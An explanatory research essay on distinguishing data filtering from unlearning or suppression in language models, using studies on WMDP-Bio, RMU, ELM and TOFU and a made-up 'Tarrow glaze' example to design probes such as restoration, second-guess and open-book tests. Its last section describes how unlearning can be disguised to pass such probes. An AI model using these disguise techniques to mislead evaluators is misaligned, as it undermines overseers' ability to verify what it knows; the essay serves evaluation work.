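With samples of this size, differences below about nine points could be due to chance. The filtered model scores poorly on the recipes and on the kilns, which appear in the same documents, but normally on everything else. The unlearned model still answers questions about the kilns but scores poorly on the village, which shares only a name with the glazes, and a gap in the training data wouldn't explain that pattern. The refusal-trained model refuses any question that contains the name, and its normal score on the kilns suggests that the developer left the documents in the training data. That score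 doesn't show that the model learned the recipes, for reasons given at the end of this section.

Real profiles may be less distinct. If the developer had used the original documents as the forget set, the unlearned model might have lost its knowledge of the kilns too, and only the questions about the village would distinguish it from the filtered model. A developer can also preserve the model's knowledge of the village by including text about it in the retain set.

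### What filtering does to related subjects

*Beyond Data Filtering* provides the clearest evidence that filtering affects neighbouring subjects. It trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. A model trained without the biology articles, 3.7% of the text, had a higher loss than an unfiltered model on unseen articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. Its loss on culture, geography and history was lower, because those subjects made up more of its training. A stricter filter that also dropped the three neighbouring subjects raised the loss on them further. These results measure how well the models predict text, and the models were too small for meaningful scores on tests like WMDP-Bio.

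O'Brien and colleagues looked for the same effect in the Deep Ignorance models. To test knowledge of harmless biology, they used MMLU's high-school and college biology exams and left out virology and one other subject because both overlap with WMDP-Bio. They report that filtering and circuit breaking each had minor effects on general capabilities.

Overall MMLU scores are a poor check on what a model knows about neighbouring facts, because high-school and college biology are only two of the exam's 57 subjects. If every subject counts equally, a fall of 20 points in both would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points. In EleutherAI's results, the weak filter lowered the overall score by 0.1 points, the strong filter by 1.7 and plain circuit breaking by 1.3.

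General biology survived even though the filters were far from precise. *Beyond Data Filtering* puts the precision of the Deep Ignorance biology classifier at 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were off target. General biology probably survived because web text covers school and college biology so often that plenty remains after a filter drops a tenth of the documents, whereas Wikipedia may explain a point in only one or two articles. The weak filter also replaced some of the dropped documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text similar.

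A model trained on filtered data can do well in college biology and still know little virology, so good scores in the broader subject don't count against a developer's claim to have filtered. To test the claim, the evaluator needs to ask about facts that appear mainly in the documents a filter would drop.

### What unlearning does to neighbours

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model's accuracy was high at every distance from the target topics. After unlearning, accuracy fell most near those topics and, for nearly all the methods, recovered with distance. It recovered smoothly after ELM, while TAR and gradient difference caused steep losses that persisted at every distance.

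They regard each profile as a signature of the method because the profiles were nearly identical across base models. That evidence covers only two of the eight methods, ELM, which they tested on four model families, and RMU, which they tested on two. A filtered model should also lose the most knowledge near the topic and less further away, so the slope alone doesn't show which treatment a model had.

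They also found that scores fell much further on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on the closest new questions. They concluded that unlearning had suppressed little beyond the exact test items. That can't be literally true of RMU, which trains on scientific papers and not on the test. Guessing may explain part of the gap. Workers who hadn't seen the relevant facts still got 46% to 48% right in a check on questions that non-experts might plausibly answer, so a model that had completely lost the neighbouring facts might still score far above 25% on the new questions.

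**Narrow forgetting** is possible, but it depends on what the developer tries to preserve. In their work on the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues also wrote questions at 16 levels of distance from the topic. The closest level, 0, covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Levels 1 to 5 cover similar subjects, such as the Columbia disaster, and the highest levels cover more distant ones. They first trained the models to forget direct questions about the disaster, with a retain set that didn't include level 0:

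| Method | Same shuttle (level 0) | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–15 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 36% | 48% | 86% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 14% | 19% | 64% |
| NPO | 16% | 21% | 38% | 85% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 34% | 87% |
| RMU | 0% | 38% | 45% | 84% |
| JensUn | 0% | 36% | 43% | 88% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 32% | 43% | 87% |

RMU and the two JensUn methods removed all the knowledge of the shuttle that the questions could detect, but left knowledge of slightly more distant subjects almost intact. The level 0 scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests there were only about 25 questions, but a fall from 44% to zero is too large to be chance. When the training also covered the shuttle's other history, much of that knowledge survived. After a model had unlearned four topics in turn, its average score at level 0 fell from 44% to between 17% and 39%, depending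 on the method.

A model that had never read about the disaster might also know little about the shuttle, because most documents about one probably mention the other. Missing data is a less likely explanation for wrong answers to the look-alike questions, which were phrased like forget-set questions but had an unrelated subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. The original model got 36% of them right. PDU lowered this to 20% without affecting general knowledge, and gradient difference lowered it to 6% but damaged the model everywhere. The PDU result is weak evidence because the set seems to have had only about 50 questions. An evaluator can still include unrelated questions phrased like those about the suspect topic.

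### Knowledge holes

Unlearning can severely damage a model's knowledge of harmless facts while barely changing its scores on broad exams. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) call these losses knowledge holes in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. A hole is a valid question, with an answer outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They report that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to up to 98.7% of their test cases. The meaning of this figure depends on how they chose the questions.

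Ko and colleagues made two kinds of question. For the *adjacent* questions, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless open-ended questions around them. For RMU, this produced 1,000 questions from 200 biology texts. A filter then removed invalid questions and those that could be answered from the forget set, leaving 105. Ko and colleagues attribute the steep cut to how much ordinary biology the forget set contains.

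For *latent* questions, they trained another model by reinforcement learning to find prompts on which the unlearned model failed. The reward was highest when a valid question drew a gibberish answer. They kept only the prompts that earned this maximum, then removed invalid ones and near-duplicates. A judge model rated the answers to both kinds from 1 to 10. The table shows how many received the lowest rating:

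| Method | Adjacent questions | Latent questions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 |
| Gradient ascent, limiting change on the retain set | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 |
| LLMU | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 |

The 98.7% is therefore 74 out of 75 questions that the search had selected because RMU failed on them. It shows that such questions exist and that the failures repeat, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one. The figures for adjacent questions are more informative, because those questions were selected without using the unlearned model's answers. The original models never received the lowest rating on adjacent questions, and RMU had barely lowered the MMLU score.

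An evaluator with only text access could write adjacent questions and rate the answers in the same way. The search for latent questions would be less useful without a comparison, because a thorough search may find bad answers from any model. Ko and colleagues did not run it on an untreated model or on one that had never learned the topic.

The holes are also hard to repair. Training the LLMU model on the questions it had failed improved its answers, but between 10% and 90% of its answers to the forget-set requests became harmful again, depending on the repair method. Another attempt added the discovered questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent questions with the lowest rating went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. An outsider can't predict where the holes will be, even for a known method, so they should spread questions widely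 around the topic.

### Choosing the forget set

Much of this damage depends on which text the developer chooses to unlearn (the forget set). In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) collected 4,616 hit songs and 50 books and studied how to turn a request to stop reproducing 50 works into a forget set.

The text of a work is rarely in one place. In one training collection, at least 147 documents contained parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", including a computer program and a restaurant review. Some of the text can also be older than the work. About 20% of the lyrics of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched text in a collection that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

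One test used keyword search to build the forget set and a variant of NPO to unlearn it. The outcome was how many passages each model could continue word for word with a probability of at least one in a thousand. Averaged over six models, this number fell by 21.4% for the works requested for suppression and by 23.4% for other works. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 29% for the requested works and by 51% for the others. Accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by only about one point on average.

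Better search would not have solved the problem, because when Jha and colleagues put the exact test passages in the forget set, the model lost almost all of the requested text but also much of the other text. They were trying to remove word-for-word recall, and facts may behave differently. But the damage depended more on the kind of text than on its subject, so a profile based only on subject could miss it. For Tarrow glazes, an evaluator might add a band of questions about recipes in another craft.

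### Does knowing the neighbours show that the model knew the fact?

Suppose a model correctly states that the Ostrey potters used alkaline glazes, that Tarrow blue turns red in a kiln with little oxygen, and that copper glazes behave this way, but doesn't state that copper colours Tarrow blue. The model may once have learned about the copper, since it has learned the facts that lead to this one and follow from it. The evidence for this is strongest when the neighbouring facts appear only in documents that also mention the copper, because a filter that drops whole documents could hardly remove the fact about copper and leave the others.

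This argument fails if the filtering was precise. The word-level filtering that Rathi and Radford used could remove "copper" from a document and keep everything around it. They note that a model which still sees the removed words as context might learn something about them anyway, which makes it harder to distinguish absent knowledge from suppressed knowledge. Filtering whole documents can also, by chance, remove copper and keep the kilns, if the few documents that mention copper are separate from those that describe the kilns.

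Suppose, for illustration, that a missing fact has intact neighbours 60% of the time after narrow unlearning, 5% of the time after filtering whole documents, and 50% of the time after filtering single words. If the evaluator considers only document filtering, the likelihood ratio is 12 in favour of unlearning. If one in five developers who filter their data removes single words and the rest remove whole documents, the chance of this pattern under filtering rises to 14% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%), and the ratio falls to about 4.

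Ordinary gaps in recall weaken the argument further. Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models couldn't directly recall a quarter or more of the facts they had encoded. One missing fact among known neighbours is therefore normal, so the evaluator should count such gaps across many facts and compare the total with the total for a harmless topic.

A model may know a consequence of a fact without having learned the fact itself. It may have worked out the consequence from general chemistry, or read a potter's notes that described the red colour without naming the metal. It may also work out the fact itself. Rinberg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces, so removing the capability completely would mean removing those pieces too.

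A model's failure to state a fact can be more suspicious when it could have inferred that fact from others it knows. A model that knows that Tarrow blue turns red without oxygen, and that copper glazes do this, should easily infer that Tarrow blue contains copper. If it regularly makes such inferences about other obscure glazes but fails for Tarrow blue, a lack of training documents mentioning the copper doesn't explain the failure well, and later training is probably interfering. This is evidence that something interferes with the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model ever learned the fact directly.

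To test whether the model learned something directly, the evaluator needs facts that can't be inferred from other facts, such as the year the Ostrey kilns closed. If the model knows many arbitrary details from the same documents but lacks the recipes, the developer probably didn't exclude those documents entirely. The developer may have removed the recipes from the text before training or made the model unlearn them afterwards, but the evaluator can't tell which from this pattern of answers alone.

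## Examples, passages and second attempts in the prompt

When a model fails a question about Tarrow blue, the evaluator can run a *restoration test* by adding a few questions about other Tarrow glazes to the prompt, each with its correct answer, and then asking about Tarrow blue again. If the model now answers "copper", and the examples neither mention copper nor let a reader work it out, the model probably knew the fact all along, because the prompt didn't supply it.

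### Three reasons a score can rise

A single right answer may be luck, so the evaluator has to compare scores over many questions. Examples can raise a score for three reasons, and each needs its own control:

| Why the score rose | Control | Expected result if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model read or inferred the answers from the examples | Test only held-out facts, which the examples neither state nor imply | The rise disappears |
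| The model learned how to answer this kind of test | Use examples from another subject in the same format | The rise is about as large |
| The model recovered suppressed knowledge | Ask about invented facts, after invented examples | The score stays lower on the invented facts |

Suppose a model scores 27% on 300 held-out questions about Tarrow glazes. Five examples about baking raise this to 34%, and five about other Tarrow glazes raise it to 52%. On 300 matched questions about made-up glazes, the model scores 33% without examples and 38% with them.

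The important comparison is between the model's final score of 52% and the 38% scored by a model that never learned the topic. A rise from 27% to 38% would only have matched that second model. The other 14 points are about 3.5 standard errors, and neither practice with the format nor better guessing explains them.

### Examples from an unrelated subject

Pan and Wang tested unlearned models with five examples in the prompt, taken either from WMDP-Bio or from MMLU's sociology exam. Each set came in two forms, as multiple choice and as open questions with the answers written out. These are the scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP-Bio:

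| Version | No examples | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, open | Sociology, multiple choice | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 27.3% | 25.1% | 25.8% | 25.3% |
| Gradient ascent, trained on a retain set | 26.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% | 32.0% | 29.4% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 35.2% | 25.8% | 32.1% | 26.9% |
| NPO, limiting change on a retain set | 25.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
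| RMU | 27.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 28.4% | 27.8% |

In the three unlearned models that gained most, multiple-choice questions about sociology produced about two thirds of the gain that those about biology did. Open-ended biology questions produced a much smaller gain, so most of the gain came from the multiple-choice format. The format's share varied more among the Zephyr-7B models that gained noticeably, from about a fifth to more than three quarters.

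Even the gain from biology examples is poor evidence of recovered knowledge. No unlearned model scored above 38% with any set of examples, while the filtered Deep Ignorance models scored about 40% without any. Gradient ascent and NPO had also damaged Llama's general abilities, lowering its MMLU score from 57% to between 25% and 30%. In a related experiment, the model first answered five sociology questions and received corrections. This raised the score of the last NPO version in the table by about eight points on both biology and MMLU, so it seems to have regained some general ability to answer exam questions.

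The RMU models' results were different and are better evidence of suppression. After five biology questions with corrections, Llama's RMU version fell from 55.2% to 23.0% on MMLU, which is mostly not about biology. Zephyr's RMU version also fell, from 54.3% to about 25%. After five sociology questions, Llama's score rose to about 61%. Llama scored exactly 22.95% after both forms of the biology questions, which suggests that it gave the same letter every time.

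If reading about a topic stops a model answering questions about history or law, a gap in the training data doesn't explain it. An evaluator can test for this effect by putting Tarrow questions before harmless ones, with equally technical questions about other glazes as a control. But the effect only shows that later training made the model react to the topic. A filtered model that later went through RMU might react the same way.

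### Why a rise or a failure can mislead

O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 16 held-out biology questions with answers in the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models then scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-broken ones. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to the examples. An evaluator who took any rise in score as a sign of suppression could therefore wrongly conclude that a filtered model had suppressed knowledge and that a circuit-broken one had not.

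The examples may have taught the filtered models which kinds of option tend to be right. This would fit the cloze results, where the models can't compare options and the examples helped the filtered ones especially little. Circuit-broken models probably gained less because the examples were biology text, which circuit breaking trains a model to scramble.

When prompting fails to restore an answer, that is also weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made Yi-6B unlearn research abstracts and program code in 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent. Its accuracy on this material (the forget set) fell from 78.9% to zero. Putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised it only to 0.01%, and rewording the inputs raised it to 0.03%. Brief retraining on the forget set then restored it to 78.2%.

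Retraining on the forget set could have taught the material again, but the same amount of unrelated text also restored accuracy to 65.7%. Some of this recovery was probably in general skill with language and code, because Xu and colleagues describe the damage as catastrophic and say it affected material the model was supposed to keep. A model this badly damaged may be unable to use examples on any subject, so the evaluator should check that examples help with harmless questions before concluding anything from their failure on the suspect topic.

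Less damaged models can fail the test too. Adding five worked examples was among the prompt changes that had little effect on Jang and colleagues' RMU, circuit-broken and PB&J models.

### Second guesses

In a second-guess test, the evaluator tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks for another. Excluding the first answer leaves three options, so blind guessing should be right 33% of the time. Pan and Wang took the most probable of the three remaining letters. Someone with only text access could delete the wrong option and ask again.

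The third column below comes from a separate run, in which the model was free to repeat its first answer:

| Model | Right first time | Changed its answer when told it was wrong | Right second time, first answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9% | 99.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9% | 98.6% | 60.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 17.6% | 36.8% |
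| Zephyr, original | 62.8% | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9% | 98.6% | 62.2% |
| Zephyr, NPO trained on a retain set | 25.5% | 99.8% | 50.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 33.2% | 34.9% |

After gradient ascent, Llama did much better on its second guesses than the original model did, but this doesn't mean that it knew more, because each model guessed again only on the questions it had failed. The original had failed a third of the questions, mostly ones it didn't know, while the gradient-ascent version had failed three quarters, including most of those the original could answer.

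We can estimate how well a model would do if it first answered at random and then recovered everything the original knew. It would get 66.9% right because the original gets those questions right. On the other 33.1%, the original prefers a wrong option. There is a one in three chance that this is the option already excluded, in which case the original's next choice is right 48.9% of the time. The expected score is

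$$0.669+0.331\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.489\approx 72\%$$

The actual 67.5% is close to this estimate, so most of the knowledge seems to have come back. But the estimate is rough. It gives 49% for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the gradient-ascent version scored 52.4%.

Pan and Wang compared only original and unlearned models, so no experiment has measured what a never-learned model would score here. It would probably beat 33% by using clues in the options. The filtered models scored 40% on four options, which is the expected score of a model that is sure of 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. Such a model would score 47% with three options. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% from the options alone, and the same calculation gives 60% for a similar model with three options.

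Llama's 67.5% after gradient ascent is above both estimates, so it is good evidence of retained knowledge. Its 60.3% after NPO is less convincing, because a very good guesser might do as well. Zephyr's 50.7% is 17 points above chance but not much above the estimate for the filtered models.

The RMU scores of 35% and 37% are suspicious for the opposite reason, because they are well below the 47% that a sensible guesser might reach. Llama's RMU version also repeated its answer 82% of the time after being told it was wrong, whereas the original almost never did. A model that never learned the topic should still respond to the correction by choosing another answer. The evaluator should check that the model changes its answers when corrected on other subjects, which the study doesn't report for its RMU models.

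When Pan and Wang used stronger unlearning, second-round accuracy fell, but the models also became much less likely to change their answers. Pan and Wang interpret this as growing rigidity rather than deeper removal of knowledge. An evaluator should therefore record both second-round accuracy and how often the model changes its answer.

For a commercial model, questions about made-up glazes can replace the missing control. The evaluator decides in advance which option counts as right, tells the model when it misses, and removes the option it chose. Suppose the model makes 200 second guesses in each set and gets 44% right on the made-up glazes and 65% on Tarrow glazes. The 21-point difference is more than four standard errors. If it got 44% on both, guessing alone could explain its success on Tarrow.

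### Open-book tests

An open-book test gives the model a passage that contains the answer. For example, the passage might say that copper colours Tarrow blue, and the evaluator then asks which metal colours Tarrow blue. Because the model only has to read the passage to answer, a right answer doesn't show whether it learned the fact in training, but a wrong one may be informative.

O'Brien and colleagues built a test of this kind from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote multiple-choice questions that experts could answer from memory and other people would find hard, but that became trivial with the abstract at hand. The models answered the questions both with and without the abstracts.

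The filtered and unfiltered models did well when they had the abstracts, but the circuit-broken models often failed even then. The likely cause is that circuit breaking scrambles the activations for the passage as well as those for the question. Other models of the same size could answer from the abstracts, so the questions weren't too hard. Those models included the filtered ones, so ignorance doesn't explain the failures either.

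Open-book failure is therefore one of the clearer signs of active suppression, provided the model can understand equally difficult passages on other subjects. Suppose it answers 94 of 100 questions correctly from passages about other glazes, but only 45 of 100 from passages about Tarrow. Missing training data is a poor explanation for a gap that large. The evaluator should count refusals separately, since a model trained to decline questions about Tarrow may have understood the passage.

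But the test can't show that the model ever learned the topic, because filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted answering from the abstracts too.

Success doesn't rule out suppression either, since some suppression methods may leave a model able to use a passage in its prompt. The study tested only circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. Its abstracts came from a standard forget set, so they probably resembled the text that circuit breaking targets. A circuit-broken model might do better with a newspaper article on the same subject, so an evaluator should try passages in several styles.

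A passage containing a false statement could help show whether a model knows the true one. If the passage says that manganese colours Tarrow blue, a model that relies on it should answer "manganese". A model that gives the true answer, "copper", and also answers correctly for many other altered facts, must have information from somewhere else. An answer that follows the passage doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, because a model that knows the fact may still follow the passage. I know of no study that has used this method to detect suppressed knowledge.

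### Whether the test supplies the knowledge

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that an evaluation can give a model the knowledge it is meant to detect. The paper's evidence comes from retraining and computer-optimised prompts, but the objection also applies to worked examples.

One experiment used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. The researchers trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions it hadn't trained on, even though they were about different people. Phi-1.5 had no suppressed knowledge of these authors to recover, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. An evaluator who tests on held-out facts therefore also has to show that the score rises further than it would for a model that never learned the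 topic.

The paper also estimates how much information a prompt could contain. An earlier study had used an optimised string of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio score to nearly 55%. With about 1,300 questions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the comparison is

$$\underbrace{1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55}_{\text{to specify the answers}}\approx 1430\text{ bits},\qquad \underbrace{100\times\log_2 32000}_{\text{capacity of the string}}\approx 1500\text{ bits}$$

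The string could therefore have held the answers in principle. It would need even less room than this, because a model gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Raising accuracy from 25% to 55% takes at least 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total. But having enough room doesn't show that the string held the answers, and the search that produced it used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers.

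A further experiment supports the objection better. The researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP-Bio test until it had overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a string for this copy. When they put the string in front of questions to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original had never gone through unlearning, so the gain did not come from recovering knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The researchers conclude that the string injected knowledge, but it may instead have improved the model's guessing.

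Hand-written examples supply much less information about the answers. The correct letters for five four-option questions contain ten bits, none of them about held-out questions if the evaluator chooses the examples before seeing the model's answers. Second-guess tests supply more, because ruling out one wrong option gives the model about 0.4 bits on every question it misses. Using a chance level of 33% instead of 25% accounts for this.

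The paper recommends that evaluators state how much information they supply. Scores also depend on the answer format. With an optimised string, Zephyr's RMU version scored 53.9% when the researchers graded it by letter, but only 26.3% when they graded the text of its answers. If worked examples restore the right letters but not the right words, the model may have recovered only its skill at choosing among options.

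A stricter check uses the *adversarial compression ratio*, which is the length of an answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. The higher the ratio, the more of the answer must have come from the model. For written answers to the paper's biology questions, the median ratio was 2.5 for the original Zephyr and 1.25 for its RMU version. But finding the shortest prompt normally requires the model's weights, and part of any ratio comes from the model's general ability to predict language.

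An outsider can get a similar safeguard by asking for arbitrary facts in free text. Suppose the model fails to give the opening years of 40 workshops that made Tarrow glazes. After five examples about other workshops, it gets 14 of the 40 right. If there were 100 plausible years for each workshop, guessing would get fewer than one right on average. Supplying those 14 dates in the prompt would take about 93 bits of information, and the examples contained none of it. The model must have learned the dates in training, and the examples only helped it retrieve them.

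## Whether unlearning can be made to look like ignorance

Most of the signs of suppression described so far are side effects of methods that don't specify what the model should answer instead. But a developer who knows the tests can choose a replacement that passes some of them. The developer could make the model assign equal probability to every option, produce fluent text, claim believably not to know, or give the full range of answers that a model would give if it had never learned the material.

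Only the last of these is the same as ignorance. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, point out that equal probabilities are correct only if a never-learned model would have no preference, and a refusal only if it would refuse. They also prove a lower limit on the mismatch. If a never-learned model gives some set of answers a total probability of $\rho$, and the unlearned model gives the same set at most $\alpha<\rho$, then

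$$\text{TV}\ge\rho-\alpha$$

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. If an ignorant model would guess copper 20% of the time and the unlearned model says it 1% of the time, the gap is at least 19 points.

### Equal probabilities for every option

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing a fact from burying it under false ones, which it calls obfuscation. A model that has learned many false stories about Tarrow blue may still hold the fact about copper. The paper's method, DF-MCQ, uses a language model to write 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person. It then trains the target model to give every option the same probability, by minimising the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the model's probabilities and equal ones. A second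 loss term keeps the model's answers about other people unchanged. FASD, which spreads out the rank of the right answer, has a similar aim.

Sun and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unlearn ten people from Wikipedia. Its accuracy on five-option questions fell from 74.3% to 18.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It also declined to answer 92.7% of open questions about these people, whereas the original model declined none. Sun and colleagues interpret the refusals as a sign that the knowledge is gone. However, they had adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, so the unlearning was partly tuned to produce refusals.

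In the yes-or-no test, the model is asked whether a person was born in the correct town, and then whether they were born in wrong ones. A model obfuscated with false stories answered yes every time. After DF-MCQ, the model answered yes to 78% of the true statements and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. The difference could be a trace of the old knowledge, but there were only 23 true statements, so the larger gap is about two standard errors. The model also answered yes to 69% and 75% of two other sets of false statements, so there is little evidence of a trace.

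DF-MCQ therefore avoids both scores far below chance and the false facts that obfuscation adds, but the evenness of its option probabilities can still distinguish it from ignorance. Entropy reached 1.61, the maximum for five options, in all five groups of questions. An ignorant model that gives cobalt 70% and the other three metals 10% each has an entropy of 0.94, well below the maximum of 1.39 for four options. A model with no preference on hundreds of questions is very unlikely to be just ignorant, but an outsider can't see this without the option probabilities. An evaluator who has only the text can still look for a score below an ignorant model's and for loss of related knowledge. Accuracy on other facts from the same Wikipedia articles fell from 76.7% to 63.2%.

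### Fluent text

ELM, the method that Hindi filler text partly undid, aims at fluency. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, build its target from the original model's own idea of a beginner. They run the model on text about the topic three times: as it is, after a statement that the writer is a novice, and after a statement that the writer is an expert. The target for each next token $x_t$ is

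$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t)\propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid\text{novice})}{P(x_t\mid\text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose the model gives copper 60%, cobalt 20%, and iron and manganese 10% each. As a novice it gives copper 30% and cobalt 50%, with the others still at 10%. As an expert it gives 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. With $\eta=1$ the target for copper is 14%, and with $\eta=2$ it is 1.4%. Either could be too low or too high, and the developer can't tell which without knowing what a never-learned model would say.

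For smaller models, ELM adds a term that trains the model on whole passages generated from this target. Zephyr-7B's answers to WMDP questions had a perplexity, measured by another model, of 6.0 before unlearning, 24.8 after RMU and 10.9 after ELM. Without the extra term, ELM's text was about as bad as RMU's, with a perplexity of 29.8. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters wrote fluently without the term. On two versions of Llama-3-8B, RMU's text had lower perplexity than ELM's, but RMU had also suppressed much less knowledge there, with WMDP-Bio scores of 46% and 49%.

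ELM removes much of the garbling, but some of the fluent text is odd. When asked about virus genomes and vaccines, one ELM model gave a vague guess and then added, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". A model that had never learned the subject would be unlikely to add that. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks coherence and that the model does worse on related subjects.

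The multiple-choice scores are a clearer sign of unlearning. All five models scored between 29.7% and 33.7% on WMDP-Bio afterward, including Llama-3-70B, which had started at 82.4%. Gandikota and colleagues count scores near 25% as success, but a 70-billion-parameter model that never learned the topic would very likely score at least 40%, as the much smaller filtered Deep Ignorance models did.

*ReLearn* (2025) trains the model on relevant answers that leave out the sensitive facts, which is a more direct way to keep its answers fluent. This could avoid the odd remarks, but the developer still has to decide what an ignorant model would have said.

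### Believable disclaimers

The method in *Distinguishable Deletion* accepts that the model's own text may break down and keeps the user from seeing it. It uses a quantity called free energy,

$$E=-T\log\sum_{v}e^{z_v/T}$$

where $z_v$ is the raw score the model gives to token $v$ before converting the scores to probabilities, and $T$ is a temperature setting. Low energy supposedly means that the model has a definite answer. Training raises the energy on forget-set text and keeps it low on retain-set text. When the finished model answers a question, the system computes the energy of the answer and, if it is above a threshold, substitutes a stock reply such as a claim that the training data didn't cover the subject.

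On TOFU, this system caught every question about the forgotten authors, even when the researchers added prompts designed to defeat it. It hides almost all garbled text. An outsider can't normally detect the gap in energy either, because adding the same amount to every raw score changes the energy but not the probabilities.

The refusals are easier to notice, because a model that had never learned the topic wouldn't decline every Tarrow question while guessing freely about made-up glazes. The method also lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score to 25.7%, which is suspiciously close to chance.

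### Copying an ignorant model's guesses

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how specific an ignorant model's guesses can be. They trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU with the same tenth of the biographies left out, using a different random seed for each. They then compared these copies with models that had learned all the biographies and unlearned that tenth. The table gives each model's negative log-probability, in nats, for four answers about the profession of the father of an author whose biography was left out. All four are among copy A's most probable answers.

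| Answer | Never taught, A | Never taught, B | Never taught, C | DPO | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
| A professional photographer | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 1,744 |
| An accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

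The three never-taught copies gave the dermatologist answer between 15% and 41% of the time, though no document had contained it. The DPO model assigned that answer a probability of about one in a billion. When it guessed, it said the father was a civil engineer, an answer the never-taught copies would almost never give in those words. Part of the difference is phrasing, since the DPO model began its sentences differently. But without a never-taught copy to compare against, an outsider would take "civil engineer" for an ordinary guess.

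Cho and colleagues also drew 100 answers to each question from an unlearned model and a never-taught one, and measured how much less probable each model's answers were under the other. None of the five unlearning methods they tried brought this gap close to the small gap between two never-taught copies. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, the gap grew as training went on.

A developer could make unlearning look more like ignorance by training directly on the outputs of a model that never learned the material, but *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) notes that such a model is typically unavailable in practice. A developer who had trained one at full size could release it instead of an imitation.

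Researchers have tried several substitutes. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) alters a question until the model no longer recognises its subject, then uses the resulting probabilities to build the training target. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes its target from the original model's predictions on inputs kept out of training. For Tarrow blue, either approach amounts to training the model to answer as it would about a glaze absent from its training data. Evaluators use made-up glazes to see how a model answers about something it never learned, so a model trained this way might pass their comparison.

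These substitutes may make the model too ignorant. A never-learned model might still know from other documents that the Ostrey potters used alkaline glazes, and infer copper from that. A model trained to treat Tarrow as an unknown word would miss the inference. An evaluator could notice this by giving the model the same clue about a made-up glaze.

Some methods have come closer to the real target. *Unilogit* (2025) reports outputs nearer to a retrained model's than those of NPO. EASE, the method of Cong and colleagues, leaves the original model unchanged and corrects its raw scores each time it runs:

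$$\ell_{\text{EASE}}=\ell_{\text{original}}-\beta^-\ell^-+\beta^+\ell^+$$

Here $\ell^-$ comes from a small assistant model trained on the forget set and on similar material that the developer wants to keep. $\ell^+$ comes from a second assistant trained only on the similar material, and adding it restores what the subtraction shouldn't have removed. The weights $\beta^-$ and $\beta^+$ are positive.

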